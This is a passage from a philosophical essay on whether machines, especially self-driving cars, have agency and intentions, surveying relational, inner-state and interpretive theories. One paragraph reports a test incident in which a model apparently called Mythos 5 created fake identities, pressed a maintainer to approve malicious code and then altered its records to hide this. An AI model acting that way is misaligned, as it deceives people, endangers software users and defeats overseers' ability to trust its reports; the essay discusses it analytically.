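But they don't always do so. If someone lets dice decide whom to visit and ignores a friend's careful advice, the dice have more impact on the decision than the friend does. The degree of impact correctly identifies what swayed the decision, but it is misleading about who was trying to sway it, since only the friend was.

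Soltanzadeh's criterion also combines two tests that can give different results. He says that something is an agent because someone perceives it as one, but also that it must really play a part in people's decisions. Suppose a pricing program raises a taxi fare and a customer takes the bus instead. The program has changed her decision, but she may not know it exists. If perception is necessary, the program isn't an agent for her, which is awkward for an account meant to guide the governance of technology. Influence seems the better test, and a regulator who investigates the fares can still come to perceive the program as an agent later.

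In the merge, all three cars are agents because each one makes the woman brake. The fixed car only acts, while the other two also evaluate. But if she brakes equally hard for all three, the account does not require their agency to differ in degree. And if she is already slowing to take the next exit and never notices the merge, even the influencing car may not be an agent for her, however accurately its program predicted her behavior.

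The account includes intention under goal setting, but it offers no way to tell whether her braking was one of the influencing car's goals or only a factor its program used to evaluate the move.

### Reading intentions from objects

Gell starts from intention in *Art and Agency* (1998). He describes a warrior facing an enemy who carries a decorated shield. An art critic might find the design beautiful, but the warrior finds it frightening, as its designer intended. Gell thought anthropologists should study art as a means by which people act on one another.

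He calls the shield an *index*, meaning a visible clue, and the warrior's inference an *abduction*, meaning a guess at what would explain the clue. Smoke is normally a sign only of fire, but a villager who takes it as a sign that farmers are burning off a field has inferred agency. A walker who finds a chipped stone on a beach may also infer agency by deciding that it is a prehistoric handaxe. Even if she decides that nobody made it, the stone becomes a clue to her own agency once she takes it home for her mantelpiece.

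Gell sees agency wherever people believe that something happened because the person or thing that started it intended it. Most other relational theorists keep agency and intention apart. But Gell was an anthropologist describing beliefs that people live by, and he said he was not concerned with whether philosophers could defend them.

Gell included his own car, a Toyota his family called Olly. He thought it considerate because it broke down only when this caused no great inconvenience. If it stranded him far from home at night, he would hold the car morally to blame, not himself or his mechanics. He knew this was irrational and called it "vehicular animism".

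Gell saw the contradiction in this, since if an agent needs intentions and a car has none, a car can't be an agent. He therefore distinguished *primary agents*, who have intentions, from *secondary agents*, the artefacts through which primary agents make their agency effective. His most serious example is the landmines that Pol Pot's soldiers laid in Cambodia. The soldiers are morally responsible because they could have acted differently, whereas a mine was bound to explode when someone stepped on it. But Gell still considered the mines agents in more than a figurative sense. A soldier with mines can do harm in places he left long ago, and Gell thought this kind of agent could not exist without the mines.

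He also denied that he was sorting the world into agents and non-agents. In his sense, an agent always has a *patient*, the person or thing it acts on. Olly is an agent only when Gell is its patient, stuck at the roadside. Gell did not believe that Olly had goals apart from the use his family made of it.

The woman in the next lane could read the same intention into any of the three cars, because a car that pulls into a tight gap looks pushy whichever program is driving it. Her inference may be partly right, since someone did intend the car to change lanes. But on Gell's account, that intention belongs to a primary agent, such as the passenger or the engineers, and the car is a secondary agent.

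Adaptive machines are somewhat harder to fit into this division. A landmine does what the soldier laid it to do, but when the influencing car inches forward at an intersection, nobody programmed that move by hand. Its designers intended it to drive efficiently among people, but it is harder to say that each manoeuvre carries out their intention. Gell's approach of looking for the primary agent behind an artefact is less helpful when the people behind it had no view about what it should do in the particular case.

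### Agency as a licence

The Gell family could decide among themselves that Olly was considerate, but a self-driving taxi needs wider agreement. In 2024 the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues proposed that researchers stop asking what agency is and study the conditions under which people start treating AI systems as agents. They call this process the *social licensing* of agency, and point out that only some people and things get such a licence and only some can issue one.

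The following year, Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* combined this idea with linguistic anthropology. Anthropologists can sometimes observe attributions of agency directly in grammar. In some languages, such as Samoan, a speaker marks "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In English, a speaker can say that a window "got broken" without mentioning the boy who broke it.

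Timaite and Castelle wanted to know what AI researchers mean by agency. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "language agent", read the most cited publications, and then followed the citations backwards and forwards. From these they chose a small number of definitions as typical examples. To compare them, they built a grid from the work of the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into two parts:

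- *Flexibility* covers control over whether a behaviour occurs, the ability to compose behaviour so as to accomplish something, and the ability to anticipate how others will react.
- *Accountability* covers other people's praise or blame, entitlement to act in a certain way, and obligation to do so. In each case, others may expect the agent to give reasons.

Their table covers six definitions published between 1993 and 1997, all of which include control and composition. Only the definition by the multi-agent systems researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi includes anticipation, and it is also the only one with any element of accountability, namely obligation. The other five treat agency purely as a property of an individual system.

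In recent writing about language models, Timaite and Castelle found companies and researchers describing agency as a useful product feature that comes in degrees. They also criticised experiments on whether models deceive people. In some of these, the researcher's prompt gives the model an aim that involves deception. They argue that the researcher has then already treated the model as something with obligations and the ability to anticipate others, and so "discovers" an agent. This criticism is fair when the prompt calls for deception, but it would not apply to a system that misled someone without such a prompt.

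Timaite and Castelle conclude that agency in this research is incoherent unless it includes accountability. Their evidence shows only that a handful of influential definitions leave out accountability, which Enfield and Kockelman include. A roboticist who uses "agent" for a system that senses and acts may be using the word in another sense. Because Timaite and Castelle chose the definitions as typical examples, their table also can't show how common each kind is in the field.

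They also oppose measuring agency, and quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that it is not useful to talk of having more or less of it. This objection clearly applies to Soltanzadeh's degrees of agency. He could answer that he compares influence over a particular outcome, not a quantity that a person or machine has. That seems reasonable, but he has no common scale for comparing, say, a year of engineering with a second of steering.

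*Agents without Agency* cites self-driving cars as a real case of licensing, since California has granted and revoked permission for them to operate. If the three merging cars all run under the same kind of permit, they have the same status, whatever their programs do. If the state withdraws the permits, the cars lose that status even though nothing in them has changed.

The flexibility half of the grid distinguishes the cars. The fixed car has control at most, because the engineers composed its behaviour in advance. The reactive car composes its own path, and only the influencing car anticipates her reaction. They all score poorly on the accountability half. A permit is an entitlement, but it is more natural to say the company holds it, and nobody expects the car to explain why it pulled in.

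If others grant agency, they can also refuse to grant it. Slave-owning societies denied many people the standing of full agents, but those people still made plans and carried them out. If agency consists in being granted that standing, we can't say that these societies were wrong about who was an agent. Soltanzadeh's account has a similar difficulty with the technician nobody listens to.

A sociologist can reply that she is reporting which statuses people grant, without endorsing them. *Reassembling Agency* (2025) takes this approach to AI in science, using "agencing" as a verb for how scientists debate and arrange what humans and machines each do. The reply is sound, but it doesn't settle whether people are right to treat something as an agent.

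### Shifting the blame

Describing machines as agents can benefit the companies that make them. If a product deletes a customer's files, the company can say "the agent" did it, and may hope that customers and courts will pay less attention to its decision to sell the product. Timaite and Castelle warn of this "agency washing" and think it gives companies a motive to promote their products as increasingly agentic.

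Suchman and Weber (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, raise related concerns about weapons, starting from the premise that killing in war is lawful only if combatants can be distinguished from non-combatants. Military planners describe a progression from automatic systems that need human control to autonomous ones that make their own decisions. Suchman and Weber reject the assumption behind this progression, that autonomy is a capacity inside the machine. They argue that practices and ways of talking produce agency and autonomy by joining humans and machines or by marking them off from each other. People chose to build the weapon, described it as autonomous, and deployed it. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, draws a similar contrast between autonomy as an essence and autonomy as a relational quality.

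Relational theorists disagree about whether their approach makes the problem better or worse. The sociologist Monica Casper argued in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhumans, as actor-network theorists do, may deflect attention from human power and accountability. If the speed bump, the driver and the town council are all actors in the same sense, it is easy to lose track of who decided to install the bump.

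Soltanzadeh's levels allow a targeting system to be an agent without reducing the agency of its designers or commander, and he leaves open whether every agent can bear responsibility. Gell called landmines agents and still blamed the soldiers. These accounts show that a machine's agency doesn't logically excuse anyone, but a company can still talk as if it did. Timaite and Castelle therefore want regulators to grant a machine the status of an agent only within a system that also settles who is accountable for it.

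### Agency without intention

Most of these theories leave out consciousness, motives and intention, and Susanne Krasmann, who writes about algorithms, does so explicitly. For her, to have agency is to make a difference, which requires none of the three. She adds that agency may involve "intentionality", by which she means that a force has a direction that we can discover from its effects. A river has such a direction, though it intends nothing. Kirchhoff similarly borrows the phrase "technological intentionality" for the way an artefact encourages some uses and perceptions over others. Neither writer is talking about intention in Anscombe's sense.

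Separating agency from intention makes machine agency easy to establish. The car changed what the woman did, so by this definition it is an agent, and we don't need to examine how it works inside. But because the definition leaves out intention, we can't infer intention from the car's effect on her. Someone who argues that the car is an agent because it made her brake, and that it must have intentions because agents do, has switched from the broad sense of agency to the narrow one.

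Gell avoids this mistake because he includes intention from the start, but he means an intention that people believe is there. He was willing to blame Olly for a breakdown while denying that it had goals of its own.

The licensing view comes closer, because accountability includes giving reasons when asked. A community that asked a machine Anscombe's question "Why?" and relied on the answers would be treating its actions as intentional. Timaite and Castelle doubt that current systems are ready for this. They say it is easy to get a language model to explain an earlier output, but that the explanation may have little to do with how the model produced it.

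An engineer could give the influencing car a display that answers the other driver's "Why did you pull in?" with "Because I expected you to brake." Drivers might come to accept such answers, and to complain when a car gave a bad one. But the answer is true only if the program chose to pull in because it predicted that the other driver would brake, whether or not drivers accept it.

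## Views that require a state or organisation in the agent itself

On inner-state views, agency and intention depend on what produces the behaviour, so a machine's effects on other people are never enough to establish either. Philosophers who hold such views disagree about which states or what kind of organisation an agent needs.

### The case against relying on effects

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders used "agent" in the broad sense, and accepted that in that sense a man called Jan does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that only Jan seems to have some control over how he changes his surroundings.

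Intentions can also exist without effects. A driver may intend to overtake on the next straight, then find that the traffic has stopped before anyone else has had to allow for her intention. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, counts people with locked-in syndrome as agents who plan and act for reasons, even though they cannot move except to communicate with their eyes and can do very little to the world directly.

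We can also keep the effects the same and change only what produces them. Suppose a technician in a distant control room turns out to have been steering the merging car. The woman in the next lane braked just as hard, and nothing on the road was different, but we now attribute the intention to the technician, not the car. Someone who starts from effects could reply that we have only traced the effect further back. That is true, but to do so we had to ask what produced the car's behaviour.

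Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, makes the same point about machines in general. A system might pass strict behavioural tests, but we would stop calling it an agent if we discovered that nothing in its architecture could plausibly support that description.

Effects can still be evidence of agency on these views. We judge other drivers by what their cars do, without examining their brains. Wong thinks we need to consider both behaviour and architecture. When we look only at architecture, we tend to start from the agents we know best, note that they have language or a central nervous system, and exclude anything built differently. So anyone who requires an inner state has to explain why that state matters.

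### Beliefs and desires that cause the action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard theory of intentional action, which grew out of Davidson's work. On this theory, an action is intentional if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states are those that make sense of the action from the agent's point of view, typically a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. For example, a driver slows down because she wants to leave the motorway and believes her exit is just after the next bridge.

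Davidson insisted on causation because people can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose the driver also wants to annoy her brother, who is following in his own car and hates being held up. Slowing down serves both desires, and her brother has to brake whichever one she acts on. On Davidson's view, if she slowed down only for the exit, that is because only her desire to leave the motorway caused her to slow down.

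It is hard to say what "in the right way" means. In Davidson's own example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such deviant causal chains as the most serious problem for the standard theory.

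Machines raise the same problem. Suppose the influencing car's program takes so long to calculate how the woman will respond that a safety timer runs out, and a backup routine steers the car into her lane. The calculation about her braking caused the move, but its result played no part. To show that the program moved the car for a reason, an engineer has to show both that the prediction led to the move and how it did.

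The standard theory requires a certain functional organisation, in which a being's desires and beliefs cause the right movements in the right way. It does not specify what the being is made of, so it does not exclude machines by definition. Davidson excluded everything except humans, because he thought that having beliefs and desires requires language. Other philosophers attribute beliefs and desires to animals when this best explains what the animals do.

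Explanations that appeal to desires can be hard to judge. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, a simpler mechanism that need not represent any goal, can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour as well as a desire can. Davidson and Anscombe required that an agent have the right states and also be able to combine them in reasoning, treating one as a premise about what to achieve and another as a premise about how to achieve it.

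### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe looked to what the agent knows, rather than to a mental cause, to explain what makes an action intentional. A man drawing a robot knows that he is drawing one, and why, without watching his hand. She called this *practical knowledge*. Zhang and Varshney, following a reading by John Schwenkler, divide it into three requirements: the agent must know that he is doing the action, know this without observation, and be able to explain why without observation. Because the agent must know what he is doing, someone who says "I didn't know I was doing that" is rejecting the question "Why?" instead of answering it.

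Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the trolley, the record is wrong, but if the man picks up margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did. Practical knowledge is like the list, because the action is supposed to fit it.

A dashboard display that reads "merging left" could resemble either the shopping list or the detective's record. If it works by measuring the angle of the wheels, it is like the detective's record. If one plan controls both the display and the steering, it is like the shopping list, and the error is in the driving if the car stays in its lane. An engineer can therefore build something with the structure of practical knowledge. Most followers of Anscombe would also want the car to be able to give its reasons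 before they would say that it knows what it is doing.

The car's passenger may not know either. If she is reading when someone asks why she is cutting in, she has to look up to find out that she is, so by Anscombe's standard she is not cutting in intentionally. Zhang and Varshney describe a similar case, in which the man drawing the robot lets an AI tool shade its arm. If asked why he shaded it that way, he can only say that the tool did it that way. A full technical explanation might not help him, because the tool's calculation need not correspond to any reason he would recognise for shading an arm.

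People who work together often lack practical knowledge of what they are doing and rely on someone else for it. A sailor hauling on a rope in a storm may not know the whole plan, but the captain does. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can rely on a machine in this way, because it doesn't understand the shared purpose. If so, perhaps nobody had practical knowledge of the merge, since the passenger was reading and the engineers never thought about this particular gap. The merge would then be nobody's intentional action, even though it was carefully calculated.

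That result is odd but may be correct. It assumes that AI systems lack consciousness and that giving reasons requires consciousness. A philosopher who thinks a system could grasp a shared purpose without being conscious has no reason to accept the result.

### Intentions as plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions are a distinct kind of state that can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Suppose that on Monday a woman is wondering whether to take Saturday's ferry to an island or spend the day in her garden. She wants to do both, which isn't irrational. Then she decides to take the ferry.

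Her decision does several things that her desires did not. It resists reconsideration, so she stops weighing the ferry against the garden unless something new comes up, such as a storm warning. It rules out incompatible options, so she turns down an invitation to lunch in town. It also requires means, so she has to book a ticket and find out when the boat leaves, though she can settle these details later. Plans, in Bratman's account, are usually partial in this way.

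Creatures like us need such states because we have little time to deliberate and a lot to coordinate. If the woman reopened the question every hour, she would never book. Her decision also helps other people plan. Her sister, who lives on the island, can arrange to meet her at the harbour because the decision will probably hold, and she doesn't need to know everything the woman wants from a weekend.

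According to *Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025), this theory of agency is the most widely accepted among researchers who study systems of many interacting agents. They implement it in software as the *belief-desire-intention model*, in which a program has beliefs about the current state of the world and desires for other states. It selects a goal from those desires and adopts partial plans for reaching it. One weakness, Swarup notes, is that a program that cannot monitor its own success may keep making new plans while an opponent defeats every one of them.

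### From being planned around to having intentions

Biggs noticed that people have to plan around adaptive machines, and concluded that the machines have intentions. Bratman's theory instead starts with a person who has intentions and explains how their stability allows others to plan around her. It doesn't follow that everything others can plan around has intentions. The sister also plans around the tide, which is more reliable than any visitor but has no intentions.

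The three merging cars show how badly the reversed inference can fail. The fixed car is the easiest to plan around once the woman knows its path, but it has the weakest claim to intentions. Some intentions also make a person harder to plan around, since the fugitive at the river may firmly intend to keep his pursuer guessing.

A more limited inference is better. If the ferry breaks down, the sister expects her visitor to look for a later boat, because the decision to come shouldn't depend on one particular boat. She can't rely on the tide in this way. If people find that a machine keeps its aim when its first method fails, and turns down tasks that would conflict with that aim, they have some evidence that it has a state resembling a plan.

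The robot looking for its missing box passes the first part of this test. For the second part, a nurse could ask it, halfway through its search, to take a tray to another floor. It might postpone the tray, hand the job to another robot, or forget the box. She would learn nothing about which of these it would do from having to step around it in the corridor.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about Mythos 5, a language model that carries out long tasks and that Anthropic had not yet released. During cyber-security testing, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

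These steps fit together as means to one end, and the last suggests that the model adjusted to an obstacle without giving up its goal. Bratman's theory would lead us to expect this kind of behaviour from an agent with a plan. But Fourie treats the episode only as anecdotal evidence. A single case cannot show how steadily a model keeps to its plans, or whether a small change in its instructions would have made it drop this one.

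### An organisation that maintains itself

The planning theory largely takes for granted that there is an agent, distinct from its surroundings, to do the planning. Enactivists ask what makes it distinct. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for being an agent:

- *Individuality.* The system must set itself apart from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary.
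- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system must be a source of activity in its surroundings, and not merely undergo what outside forces do to it.
- *Normativity.* The system must regulate this activity according to norms, which on this account come from what it needs in order to continue existing.

They treat space and time as the domains over which agency extends, at larger or smaller scales, and not as further conditions.

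To explain individuality, Barandiaran and colleagues consider a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp. We can call these things a workplace, but they belong together only because someone finds the grouping useful, since nothing about them separates them from the rest of the office. A clock's parts are physically connected, but which of them count as parts of the clock still depends on someone who wants to tell the time. The philosopher Hans Jonas said that a living thing owns its identity, while an artefact has its identity on loan from us.

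The second condition is hard to state, but the proposed version requires an agent to modulate its exchanges with its surroundings from within, however little energy this takes. Another proposal requires the agent to supply the energy for what it does, as a cell does when it pumps ions through its membrane. But a gliding bird seems to be acting even though the wind carries it and it moves its wings only slightly, because it uses the wind to get where it is going.

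A tremor in Parkinson's disease, another of their puzzle cases, shows why the third condition matters. The movement comes from within the body, but the person is not regulating it to suit any goal or norm. A bacterium swimming towards food meets this condition, because if it regulates its movement badly, it runs out of what it needs to rebuild itself and dies.

These conditions define an agent as an autonomous organisation that helps to sustain itself by adaptively regulating its exchanges with its environment. Even very simple protocells can meet this definition. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) develops the same idea by grounding agency in self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium, which last only as long as matter and energy flow through them.

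A cell that stops exchanging matter with its surroundings usually falls apart, whereas a parked car is still a car a year later. Barandiaran and colleagues write that people usually describe robots as agents only because their parts form a single moving object and the whole performs in a way that some observer or designer finds useful. Fourie reports that a later paper by Barandiaran and Almendros applies the three conditions to current language models and concludes that they are not agents.

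A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger comes a little closer to meeting the definition, because its own actions keep it running. But the charger doesn't help it build or repair its body, and the manufacturer decided what counts as one vacuum cleaner. The definition is not restricted to living organisms, so a machine that produced and repaired its own parts might satisfy it.

One regress argument for the individuality condition shows only that some agents must mark themselves off from their surroundings. According to the argument, if an agent needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end. But once there are people, they could draw the boundary around a robot, so the robot wouldn't have to mark itself off.

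The enactive conditions also describe a minimal kind of agency, which a protocell can have without intending anything. Something can therefore be an agent on either the enactive account or the standard theory without being one on the other. A bacterium is an agent on the enactive account but may have no beliefs or desires, while a car might have states that work like beliefs and desires without being an agent in the enactive sense.

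### Whether machines have beliefs and desires now

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks we have good reasons to view many existing AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. He defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state of affairs to achieve or a ranking of such states of affairs. These definitions mention only the function of an internal state, so a state in a computer can satisfy them just as a state in a brain can.

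List argues that the objection that an AI system is only an algorithm would apply equally to people. We can describe someone raising her arm at a committee meeting in terms of electrical signals in her nerves, but it is still true that she raised it because she meant to vote yes. The more detailed description may even hide the explanation, because many different patterns of signals would have carried out the same intention.

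He draws on Dennett's idea of treating a system as an agent when this explains it well, but he takes a good explanation to be evidence of agency, not what agency consists in. A driving licence is similarly evidence that someone can drive, but it is not the ability itself. His view is therefore an inner-state view, because he holds that a system really has or lacks the relevant states.

Whether language models have such states is disputed. They may answer the same question differently when a user rephrases it, which suggests that the answers don't reflect a stable belief. But List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a model trained only to predict text might develop beliefs as a by-product, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. He also cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and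 dates. These findings support the view that models have representations, but a representation that isn't used in pursuing a goal would not be a reason for acting.

Dung adopts a stricter definition of belief. A system's information must be separate enough from its motives to combine with different ones, and it must also combine with other information and respond to new evidence. The influencing car partly meets this definition. Its model of the driver is separate from its score, and Sadigh and colleagues could use the same kind of model to make a driver brake or change lanes. But the researchers combined the model with a new aim, whereas a driver who knows where her exit is can herself use that knowledge for whatever she comes to want next.

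### Goals that someone else has set

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, denies that any existing AI system has agency in a meaningful sense. He says agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an outcome that could have been different, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their goals from outside, and that they either behave deterministically or contain randomness that their developers deliberately added.

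Rehak applies this to cars. In engineering, "autonomous" originally meant only that a machine was more flexible than a conveyor belt in how it did its task. Developers still set the goals and rules, and the system then pursues the task dynamically. He would therefore replace "autonomous driving" with "automated driving".

Some of these requirements are doubtful. A planning program that computes its moves from a model of the driver seems to contain an internal representation, so the claim that AI systems have none is hard to accept. Determinism is also a weak objection, since List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers thought free will was compatible with it.

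The objection about external goals is more serious, but human goals often come from outside too. A dispatcher gives a delivery driver an address, and she intends to get there though she didn't choose it. If she takes a back road to avoid roadworks, nobody gave her that goal. Similarly, the influencing car's program arrives at a move that depends on this particular woman braking, though no engineer made her braking a target. Rehak could reply that the program does so only because of the score the engineers wrote, but the delivery driver is on the back road only because of the address, and taking it was still her decision.

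The difference may be that the delivery driver can ask whether the job is worth doing, and can resign, while the car can't reject its score. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires move them, and the car has no such concern. But Alfred Mele has defended the standard theory by distinguishing intentional action from its more refined forms, such as self-controlled or autonomous action. A toddler who grabs a biscuit does so intentionally without reviewing her desires. So Rehak's argument gives us good reason to deny that the car governs itself, but weaker reason to deny that it has intentions.

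### Agency by degrees

Dung thinks that no single requirement can do everything we want from the idea of agency. He describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness.* The system seeks certain states in many situations and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them.
- *Autonomy.* It starts its own behaviour. At higher levels, it relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
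- *Efficacy.* Its behaviour changes the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning.* Its decisions depend on one another over time, and it has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching only for what they make possible later.
- *Intentionality.* It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

One system can score higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others, so we can't always say which has more agency. Effects count towards the efficacy dimension. A car that changes lanes unsupervised scores higher on efficacy than a chatbot whose user has to carry out its suggestions. But we can't infer from a high efficacy score how a system scores on intentionality, the dimension that corresponds to acting for reasons.

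In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) also reject a single threshold, partly because many of the thresholds philosophers have proposed would exclude infants and bonobos. They argue that a machine can have social agency without intentions or consciousness if it responds to social norms and intervenes in people's relationships.

They try to show that chatbots meet the three enactive conditions in the social world: a chatbot is a distinguishable partner in a conversation, it shapes the conversation through its own internal constraints, and it follows norms. The chatbot Sparrow, for example, has 23 built-in rules. But these conditions are looser than the original ones. Barandiaran and colleagues required a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings, while a chatbot counts as a separate partner because people talk to it as one. Sparrow's rules come from its developers,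 and it doesn't need to follow them to continue existing. They show that chatbots take part in social life, which is enough for their purposes, but they don't answer the enactivists who deny that chatbots are agents.

Symons and Abumusab judge that a self-driving car can have a high level of agency in controlling its movements on a motorway but little or no social agency. They give the example of an emergency vehicle trying to get through a narrow street. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let it pass, while pedestrians in San Francisco might be alarmed, so a driver has to know what people in that city expect. The influencing car is better in one respect, because it predicts how another driver will respond, but it could predict that she will brake without representing any norm about who should give way.

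### What the three cars have inside

The main requirements give these results for the merging cars:

| Requirement | Fixed car | Reactive car | Influencing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires, defined by function | None | A forecast and a score play these roles in a limited way | The same, with a prediction of the woman's response to each move |
| Practical knowledge | None | None | None |
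| Plans that resist reconsideration | A path, but no decision to take it | None, if it keeps recalculating | None, if it keeps recalculating |
| Self-maintaining organisation | None | None | None |

We can check the first requirement with a test that List proposes. A mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted without the state, and would have acted with it in other similar circumstances. If the influencing car's program had predicted that the woman would hold her speed, the car would have stayed in its lane. If it had predicted that she would yield at a similar gap a mile further on, it would have crossed there. So the prediction controlled the move. This does not show that the car *aimed* at her braking, because a driver can rely on something without aiming at it.

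The result is less obvious on Bratman's planning theory, under which the influencing car might have something like beliefs and desires but no intentions. Programs of this kind commonly recalculate their best move many times a second. The car may complete its merge only because each calculation happens to give the same answer, and it would abandon the merge as soon as one did not. A human driver who has decided to merge doesn't keep reopening the question. The fixed car doesn't either, but it has no decision to stick to because it never weighed any options.

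A car could also behave like the influencing car without predicting anything about the woman. Dung distinguishes *goal-directed control*, in which a system works out each action's outcome and how valuable that outcome is, from *habitual control*, in which it has learned only which actions tend to work in which situations. Engineers could train a car by trial and error until it cut into short gaps whenever another car was close behind. The merges would have succeeded in training because other drivers braked, but nothing in the car would represent their braking.

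The two cars might look exactly alike from the next lane. An engineer could tell them apart by changing the score so that making other people brake lowers it. The influencing car would stop cutting in at its next calculation, while the car with the habit would keep doing so until further training changed it.

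## The interpretive view: intention as the description that best predicts behaviour

The woman in the next lane can't inspect the car's program, but she already predicts other drivers by considering what they want and what they can see, then working out what it would make sense for them to do next. Dennett built his version of the interpretive view on this everyday method.

### Three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares three strategies for predicting behaviour:

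- *The physical stance.* We work from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- *The design stance.* We assume that a thing will do what its maker designed it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics.
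- *The intentional stance.* We treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will pursue what it wants in the light of what it believes.

Dennett suggests, as a first rule, attributing to a system all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A lorry driver who has been following a bus for a mile knows that the bus is there. To say that he doesn't, we need a special reason, perhaps that he has fallen asleep.

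"Intentional" is used here in a technical sense, for any state that is about something, including beliefs and hopes as well as intentions. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes this sense from the narrower one, which concerns what someone intends to do. So even if we can predict a car's behaviour by taking the intentional stance, we can't yet conclude that the car intended to make anyone brake.

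Dennett's main claim is that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This seems to count far too many things as believers. We could explain why a lectern never moves by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

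Dennett counts even the thermostat among things with beliefs, since it turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. But its beliefs have very little content. The same mechanism would control the water level in a tank just as well, so little about it is specific to heat. If we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would need a far more complicated internal structure, which would suit fewer other jobs. Dennett sees the difference between the thermostat and us as only one of degree, though an enormous one.

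### What planning around a machine adds

Dennett first explained the stance with the example of someone playing chess against a computer. In principle, she could predict its moves by tracing the currents in its circuits or by following its program, but by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope was to assume that the computer would make the most rational move available. This assumption rarely identifies a single move, but it may narrow the legal moves to half a dozen worth considering.

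People who have to plan around a machine have a practical reason to adopt the intentional stance. Dennett writes that one can always refuse to adopt it toward a chess computer "and accept its checkmates".

The chess player may also need to consider what information the computer has, including about her own weaknesses. The woman on the motorway is in a similar position with the influencing car. If she is towing a heavy trailer, she may reason that the car won't rely on her to brake quickly, and so hold her speed. Biggs thought that we have to take account of a machine's "apparent worldview", and this example shows how doing so could help.

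People who plan around a machine also continually test their description of it. Being wrong about a lectern has no consequences, but a driver who misjudges a car may brake unnecessarily or crash. If she expects the car to pull in and it keeps holding back, she has to revise the desires or expectations she attributes to it.

However, the intentional stance may predict badly even when she needs a prediction. If it predicts well, she still may not have needed it, because "these cars cut in when there's a gap" might have worked equally well. To choose between the two descriptions, she has to compare how well each predicts the same behaviour.

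### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. A *device* hypothesis describes a system by a rule that turns its inputs into outputs. An *agent* hypothesis describes it by a goal and predicts that it will usually take one of the best actions for reaching that goal.

The observer considers many hypotheses of each kind, weighted by how plausible she found them before she started watching. Let *G* be the probability that the agent hypotheses together gave to the outputs she then saw, given the inputs, and let *D* be the probability that the device hypotheses gave to them. If she began with no preference between agents and devices, Bayes' rule gives:

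*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Orseau and colleagues tested this by moving a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They compared agent hypotheses, in which the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with device hypotheses, in which it was reacting to whatever was in front of it and to its own last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses made its path about 940 times as probable as the device hypotheses did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypotheses did better by a factor of more than 200 million.

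The triangle counted as an agent even when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that needed only 36. When it followed the walls, it was classified as a device, although an observer might be tempted to say that it wanted to avoid them. The device result is less informative than it looks, because the only goals considered were reaching the four balloons, so avoiding walls could not have been identified as a goal.

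In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the observer allowed for changes of goal, she would conclude that the triangle was almost certainly an agent. If she assumed that it had a single goal, the device hypotheses explained its movement better. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases, and call the probability subjective.

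It can also depend on how much computing she can do. A general enough device hypothesis can contain a program that works out what an agent would do, so it can imitate any agent with a fixed amount of extra length. If running time isn't penalised, device hypotheses never fall far behind agent hypotheses, however long she watches. As one remedy, the group considers giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

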